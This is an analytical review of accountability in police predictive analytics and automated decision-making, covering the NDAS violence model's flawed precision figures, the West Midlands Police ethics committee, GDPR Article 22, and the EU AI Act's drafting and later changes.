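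In hindsight, the precision figure was suspiciously high. A list that is right 54 per cent of the time, when the background rate is 0.05 per cent, is about a thousand times better than picking names at random. First offences are hard to predict, so a statistician who sees such a result should look for a mistake.

In July 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee about a flaw in the model's code. The developers had believed that 54% of the people on the West Midlands list and 74% of those on the West Yorkshire list would go on to offend. They now said the true figures were "significantly lower". They had corrected the code, but the model was not ready for use.

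They also tried five definitions of what the model should predict, and precision rose sharply when they dropped all three of their conditions: that the offence be the person's first, that it involve a weapon, and that the weapon be a gun or a knife. Precision can rise this way without the model getting better at spotting dangerous people, because more predictions will be correct if more kinds of offence count. Raab's 2012 chapter argued that critics must be able to question an organisation's categories, and the choice of target matters here as much as the definition of unemployment does to a claim about jobs.

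The change also weakened the case for the model. Dale had offered a way to reach people before their first serious offence, but many of those at the top of the revised list had already had a lot of contact with the police. The NDAS team therefore proposed using the scores to narrow down lists that forces were already making. West Midlands Police, for example, had a scheme called Guardian that selected people for help to prevent knife crime. In a reconstruction from past data, 24 of the 65 people selected for Guardian (37 per cent) went on to commit serious violence within two years. The model rated 29 of the 65 as at elevated risk, and 13 of those 29 (45 per cent) did so.

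The model would have moved the other 36 people down the list, and 11 of them (31 per cent) also went on to serious violence. With groups this small, the gap between 45 and 31 per cent could easily be due to chance. The team called the results preliminary and said it would have to run the comparison several more times. On this evidence, the model might have helped a little, but it could also have taken help away from people who needed it.

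### Predicting places

Another kind of model forecasts crime by area, without naming anyone. In July 2020 the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) recorded a proposal to use the times and places of past crimes to forecast how many knife crimes would occur in broad areas over four weeks. By December 2025 West Midlands Police were using a similar forecast for one-kilometre squares to help decide where the Guardian team should patrol.

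A forecast of this kind does not give individuals a risk score, but it can harm a neighbourhood. The NDAS team explained how in its July 2020 paper. If police send more officers to an area, they record more there, and a model trained on those records then leads them to send still more. Where people of one ethnicity live close together, location also acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The team had kept location out of its earlier models for these reasons, but proposed using it in a model of gun crime because it saw a pressing need to protect the communities affected.

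That may be a reasonable choice, but a data protection assessment is not well suited to testing it. An assessor would have to compare how police treat people in different areas over months or years, and ask residents what the extra patrols are like. Wright and Raab's wider assessment allows for such questions, although their list of principles is mostly about individuals.

### How much could the committee do?

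Raab's three levels of accountability concern information privacy, so applying them to this committee goes beyond his chapter, but they fit the case well.

The police did well at the first level, reporting on their actions. They had to publish the committee's project proposals, minutes and advice, and the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The emergence of predictive policing* says this requirement made the force more open. Anyone can therefore read that the serious violence model failed, and roughly how much the developers had misjudged it.

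The committee met about half of the second level, at which an audience questions the account and can offer another. Its questions were good, and for the modern slavery model it also specified part of the account. It asked the developers to state how many people the model would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly and how many it would miss. The team agreed to put these figures on the tool's opening page. Raab had not said in his chapter what a good account contains, and the committee's request is a practical answer for one kind of system.

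But the committee could not easily produce an account of its own. Marion Oswald, a law professor who has chaired it from the start, wrote that it relied on the police to explain how the analysis connected to the policing problem and how it might affect people. In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald 2022), she added that the committee could not start investigations and had not yet been able to monitor a tool in live use. It had reviewed eighteen projects between April 2019 and September 2020, four of them from NDAS. Committee members debated whether 54 per cent was good enough for the violence model, and the developers told them only later that the number was wrong.

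The wider public had less chance to ask questions. The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) records that in March 2020 the project team accepted that it needed a strategy for public engagement, especially on serious violence, but expected this to wait until the Covid-19 crisis eased.

Raab's third level of accountability requires sanctions, which the committee lacks. It has no budget or powers, and the chief constable and the commissioner decide whether a project proceeds. It can publicly refuse its approval, which an elected commissioner may find awkward to ignore. Other bodies have stronger powers, such as the ICO, which can enforce data protection law and sent three officials to observe the November 2019 meeting.

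In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) studied the committee's influence, partly through 26 interviews. They concluded that such a body can make police AI more valid and more responsible, and can teach the police about ethical, scientific and legal problems. To do this, the committee needs a clear function, a place in the wider system of oversight, and visible backing from the chief constable and the commissioner. It also needs members who represent the community, and it needs officers to explain how they will use a tool's results.

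Oswald led this study of the committee she chairs, and Claire Paterson-Young was a member of the committee in 2019. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* notes that other members of the team did the interviews and analysis, which reduces the conflict of interest. Even so, the study's conditions are probably more informative than its praise, since people close to a committee have little reason to exaggerate its shortcomings.

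People whom a model scores as likely to commit violence have the most at stake. Dale told the committee that the police would inform people when they acted on a prediction, and that anyone who objected could ask for a review, complain to the force and then go to the national police complaints body. Those at the meeting agreed that a further layer of review was worth exploring, and the deputy chief constable said that NDAS would work to define it. All of these routes start with the police contacting the person, so someone on the list who was never contacted would not know they had anything to complain about.

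## Automated decisions, the EU AI Act and who should judge, 2021 to 2026

The West Midlands committee gave ethical advice that the police were free to ignore. In *Ethical Dimensions of the GDPR, AI Regulation, and Beyond*, Hijmans and Raab (2021) asked what ethical judgement can add to enforceable law and who should exercise it. Most of the article revises a 2018 paper on the GDPR, and a shorter part deals with the AI Act, which the European Commission had just proposed. Hijmans was president of the litigation chamber of Belgium's data protection authority, so the article partly concerned his own work.

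### Accountability beyond the letter of the law

Article 24 of the GDPR requires a data controller to take the measures needed to comply and to be able to show that it has taken them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law* describes a narrow reading of this requirement, which is that the controller must have evidence of compliance. Hijmans and Raab thought accountability went beyond legal responsibility. An accountable controller also tries to respect the principles behind the rules, and it explains its conduct even where the GDPR does not explicitly require it to. On this view, even if the law allowed the lender in the earlier example to use browsing patterns, the lender would still owe the public an explanation of why it thinks it is right to refuse 92 people who would have repaid in order to avoid 8 who would not.

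The authors link this wider duty to corporate social responsibility and, drawing on Kant, to good will. This risks repeating the confusion of responsibility with accountability that Raab complained of in 2012, although they ask for an account of conduct as well as ethical conduct.

The wider duty is hard to enforce. Hijmans and Raab found it difficult to imagine a DPA imposing a large fine on a company for neglecting ethical considerations that the GDPR does not spell out. They saw more room in civil claims for compensation, where a court might consider a company's ethical choices. Ethics can also affect the size of a fine for an ordinary breach, since the DPA has to consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. Their doubt about fines for neglecting ethics seems right as a prediction and also in principle, because a company should be able to find out in advance what a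 regulator can punish. But without such fines, the wider duty lacks the sanctions of Raab's third level.

### Human involvement in automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must still let an applicant have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

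Hijmans and Raab defended the rule partly by arguing that automated decisions can dehumanise people. They also made a practical argument based on opacity. They thought it unfeasible to explain an algorithm's choices to the person concerned, and doubted that an organisation could even describe the logic meaningfully. A person the algorithm has put in the wrong category must then prove the mistake without seeing how it happened, and the burden of proof may be extremely high.

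The claim about opacity is too broad. A lender whose score adds up ten weighted factors can tell an applicant which ones lowered her score, though this is much harder with a large neural network. But an explanation does not remove the burden of proof. An applicant who learns that her browsing pattern counted against her still has to show that she is one of the 92.

Hijmans and Raab gave two examples of people getting redress, both involving Google. In the right-to-be-forgotten cases, the EU's Court of Justice let people ask for the removal of search results that disclosed irrelevant and harmful information about them, with a human involved in the decision. In the second example, Bettina Wulff, the ex-wife of a former German president, sued because searches for her name brought up words such as "escort". She could see the harm by typing her own name, and she could go to court. Someone refused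 a loan usually cannot see how a model affected the decision, so these examples probably make redress look easier than it is. Hijmans and Raab also asked whether internet companies should act to prevent such harm before anyone complains. They tentatively answered that humans should stay in charge, with "meaningful human control" over the system.

The opposing case is that machines may decide better. An algorithm that decides who may enter a country does not get tired or dislike someone's accent, and a well-trained one may wrongly admit or refuse fewer people. The article sets out this argument but notes that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who had examined both fairness and efficiency, did not conclude that machines were superior in either. The answer must depend on the system and on the people it would replace. An auditor can also run the same model on thousands of past cases and count its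 mistakes, which nobody can do with a border officer's hunches. The article does not mention this advantage.

A human reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot tell which of the 100 refused applicants would have paid. She needs other evidence, such as payslips, the time to read it, and the authority to overrule the model. Without these, she will probably approve whatever the model suggests. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people often cannot do the checking that such policies expect of them. Human review can therefore help an individual with unusual circumstances, but it is a poor way to discover that a model is unfair to a whole group.

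A 2023 ruling by the EU Court of Justice has since made Article 22 harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders and left the final decision to them. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. In 2021 the government consulted on whether to remove Article 22 from UK law, as a task force on regulatory reform had proposed. The Information Commissioner's Office objected, and suggested extending the article to partly automated decisions instead. Parliament did neither, and in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 it replaced Article 22 with rules that allow significant automated decisions on most legal grounds, if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest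 the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Under the 2025 Act, the refused borrower can still ask for a human to review the decision, but the lender no longer needs one of the old exceptions before automating it. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should stop organisations from avoiding the rules by adding a token reviewer. However, it lets a minister specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. This is in tension with Hijmans and Raab's view that such standards should come from bodies at some distance from government.

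### The draft AI Act

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few uses, including some kinds of covert manipulation, and put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most other systems came under voluntary codes of conduct. Hijmans and Raab feared that commitments to ethics and rights would be weaker than business and state interests in using AI.

Their main complaint was that the draft said much about trust and fundamental rights in its explanatory memorandum and recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, but much less in its articles, which create the duties. They called the preliminary material "ethical window-dressing". They overstated the contrast by listing transparency among the values missing from the articles. The draft had an article on transparency for high-risk systems, and they themselves discuss another that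 exempted some police systems from transparency requirements. Fairness is a better example, but the word's absence is weak evidence, because the draft required developers to examine their training data for possible bias, which is a duty of fairness.

Hijmans and Raab made a stronger case about remedies. They quoted a description of the draft as "stitched together" from several bodies of law, including 1980s product safety regulation. Under that kind of regulation, a toy manufacturer has to show that a toy is safe before selling it, but the child's parents take no part in the check. The draft likewise required a conformity assessment for a high-risk system, usually carried out by the developer itself, and gave the people the system would judge no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor broadly welcomed the draft but criticised this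 gap in a joint opinion. Hijmans and Raab thought the GDPR's rights for individuals could have served as a model.

Because the product safety approach tests a whole system before it affects anyone, it is more likely than individual complaints to reveal unfairness to a group, a merit they did not consider. A good law would combine such tests with a right to complain.

The drafters also had reasons for keeping the heavy duties narrow. RTAU's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act highlights the need* (2021), a post on a British government blog, described the aims as consistent rules across the EU, legal certainty, investment and innovation, and public trust. A spam filter needs less paperwork than a model that ranks suspects, and a small firm might give up on a useful product if the rules treated both alike. Narrow duties also give regulators with few technical staff less to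 supervise. Hijmans and Raab quoted the memorandum's promise to keep to the "minimum necessary requirements", but did not say which additional duties would have justified the extra burden.

In *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, Smuha et al. (2021) asked for a clearer definition of AI, a way to revise the list of banned practices, and a ban on emotion recognition systems. The final Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

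### Clarke's fifty principles

Hijmans and Raab turned to Roger Clarke, whose list of privacy types Wright and Raab had built on, for a measure of the draft's ethical content. In *Principles for Responsible AI*, Clarke (2019) had merged proposals from other organisations into 50 principles under ten themes, such as ensuring human control and delivering transparency. Some principles are procedural, such as auditing safeguards, and others are as broad as respect for autonomy. In *Would the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act Deliver the Necessary Protections?*, Clarke (2021) matched the draft's provisions to these principles.

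The draft scored 50 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the ethics guidelines that the Commission's own High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The draft's score varied greatly between risk levels, and Clarke called the provisions for the least risky systems "empty". He judged the draft a failure in terms of principles and ethics.

A score like this can show which topics a document leaves out, but not how much protection people would get. The expert group's guidelines were voluntary and the draft was going to become law, so a company could ignore everything that earned the guidelines 74 per cent, but not the binding part of what earned the draft 50. The guidelines also had an advantage because Clarke built his yardstick from documents of much the same kind. Another assessor might match the provisions differently, and Clarke is not a complete outsider to the argument, since he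 and Raab wrote together in 2016 on the faults of a British framework for data ethics.

### The AI Act as adopted

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, addresses part of the criticism about remedies. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. It goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also applies when a human made the final decision with the system's help. The person can also complain to a regulator, although the Act does not guarantee a ruling.

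Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private firms such as lenders that score borrowers, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the harm it might do them. This is much closer to what Wright and Raab wanted than a data protection assessment is. However, a private lender reports the results to the supervisor and does not have to publish them, so a consumer group could not use them to challenge the lender's account.

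The complaint about values in the preamble is still partly justified. *Recital 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to the expert group's seven principles, among them fairness and accountability, and describes them as "non-binding". Several of the principles, including human oversight and technical robustness, have binding counterparts for high-risk systems. The Act leaves social and environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

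In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. For uses such as lending and policing, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The EU has since agreed to simplify its AI rules while keeping safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Under the Commission's proposal, a lender might not have to make a rights assessment until six years after Hijmans and Raab's article.

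Not all supporters of simplification want weaker duties across the board. In *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, Czarnocki (2025) argued for light regulation of organisations that pose little risk to democracy and rights, combined with a "duty of loyalty" to act in the best interests of the people whom data processing may affect. This resembles Raab's idea of the controller as a steward. Raab, however, was mainly concerned with whether the steward has to explain its actions, while the duty of loyalty governs the actions themselves.

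### Is the ethics cosmetic?

Critics of the turn to ethics say that companies and governments adopt ethical principles to make dubious practices look respectable or to delay regulation. Hijmans and Raab conceded that these criticisms were often well argued and that it was easy to show organisations using ethical language to cover up what they did. But they argued that ethics should be "a complement" to enforceable legislation and never a substitute. An organisation that cares only about compliance will do the minimum and treat the law as a checklist, and general rules cannot settle every case.

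The history of the AI Act gives them some support, because work on ethics helped to bring about a binding law. When the Commission set up the expert group in 2018, it planned no new regulation. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly note on the Act, the Commission changed course partly because the group pointed out legal gaps. Campaigners' demands for mandatory duties and some companies' wish for legal certainty also contributed. A sceptic could fairly answer that the Commission needed the law because guidelines were not enough.

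The reply works best where a strong law exists. If the law is weak or late, ethics has nothing to complement, and an organisation can point to its principles in the meantime. A practical test is whether ethical advice ever leads an organisation to give up something it wanted, such as a project.

### Who should judge?

Hijmans and Raab argued first that protection from surveillance should not depend on the government of the day, or on a majority that prioritises public order, and that this applies even more strongly to ethical questions. They therefore thought it made sense to set ethical standards at some distance from government. DPAs have the necessary independence, but Hijmans and Raab doubted that they were fully equipped for the task. The European Data Protection Supervisor had set up a temporary ethics advisory group, which they took as a possible sign that it needed help.

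They proposed that organisations should make ethical judgements about their own use of data, as part of being accountable, but that industry and civil society should both have a say in the wider standards. Ethics committees for the EU, a country or an industry could develop those standards and guide decisions in particular cases. The committees could also advise the DPAs, without replacing them or reducing their role.

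The difficulty with an ethics committee is its legitimacy. Hijmans and Raab wanted wide agreement on what is good and bad, but they accepted that a society may not agree and thought worldwide agreement unlikely. Voters who reject an ethics committee's values cannot remove it as they could a government. An advisory role makes this less serious, since parliament still writes the law and a DPA still answers to the courts, but it also makes the committee easy to ignore. Hijmans and Raab said they were not offering a full model, and they left open who would appoint the members and whether a DPA would have to give reasons for rejecting the committee's advice.

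The AI Act divides supervision among several bodies. Police uses of high-risk systems come under data protection authorities or authorities with equivalent independence, and a bank's uses normally come under the financial regulator. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a system's documentation. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but it also wants Europe's AI industry to grow. According to Digital Watch, its draft procedures for evaluating these models provide for independent experts. That should help, although the Commission would still make the decisions.

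*Scottish Biometrics Commissioner review of functions consultation response* (2026) questioned whether a duty to "promote" biometrics might compromise the independence of the commissioner, who oversees their use by the police. It also warned that the office's limited capacity could restrict its oversight.

### Raab's public work since 2021

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called Raab as one of three witnesses at the first evidence session of its inquiry into new technologies in law enforcement, which opened in May 2021. In its March 2022 report, the committee said it was taken aback by the spread of AI tools without proper oversight, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022). It recommended legislation with clear principles, an independent body to support those who design and deploy the tools, and more power for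 local ethics committees, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice* (2022). These proposals fit well with Raab's published views, but they are the committee's conclusions, not his testimony.

He also joined a British and Japanese project on AI that examined how culture affects the meaning of privacy, agency and trust. This bears on his and Hijmans's doubt that the world could agree on ethical standards. *Privacy, agency and trust in human-AI ecosystems* (Wright, Leslie and colleagues, 2021), a report Raab co-wrote, presented interim results from interviews and surveys with 95 people in the two countries, including members of the public and experts on data-intensive technology in healthcare. In November 2023 he published "Reflections on 'Safe' AI" on the CRISP blog.

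Much of his other work has been on advisory bodies. The University of Edinburgh lists him as a member of Police Scotland's Independent Ethics Advisory Panel and of a Scottish Government expert group on digital identity, and as a former member of the government's National Digital Ethics Expert Group. That group's report, *Building trust in the digital era*, does not list him among its experts, and its editors decided its conclusions, so it is not evidence of his views.

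The university also lists him as a member of the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group. The Home Office sponsors the group, which advises it on biometric and forensic material and on projects that use large datasets. The group's *annual report 2022 to 2024* (2025) describes its role as "challenging and supporting" the ethical basis of the department's priorities. The group is closer to government than the standard-setting bodies Hijmans and Raab had in mind, though this probably gives its members a chance to raise objections before a project is finished.
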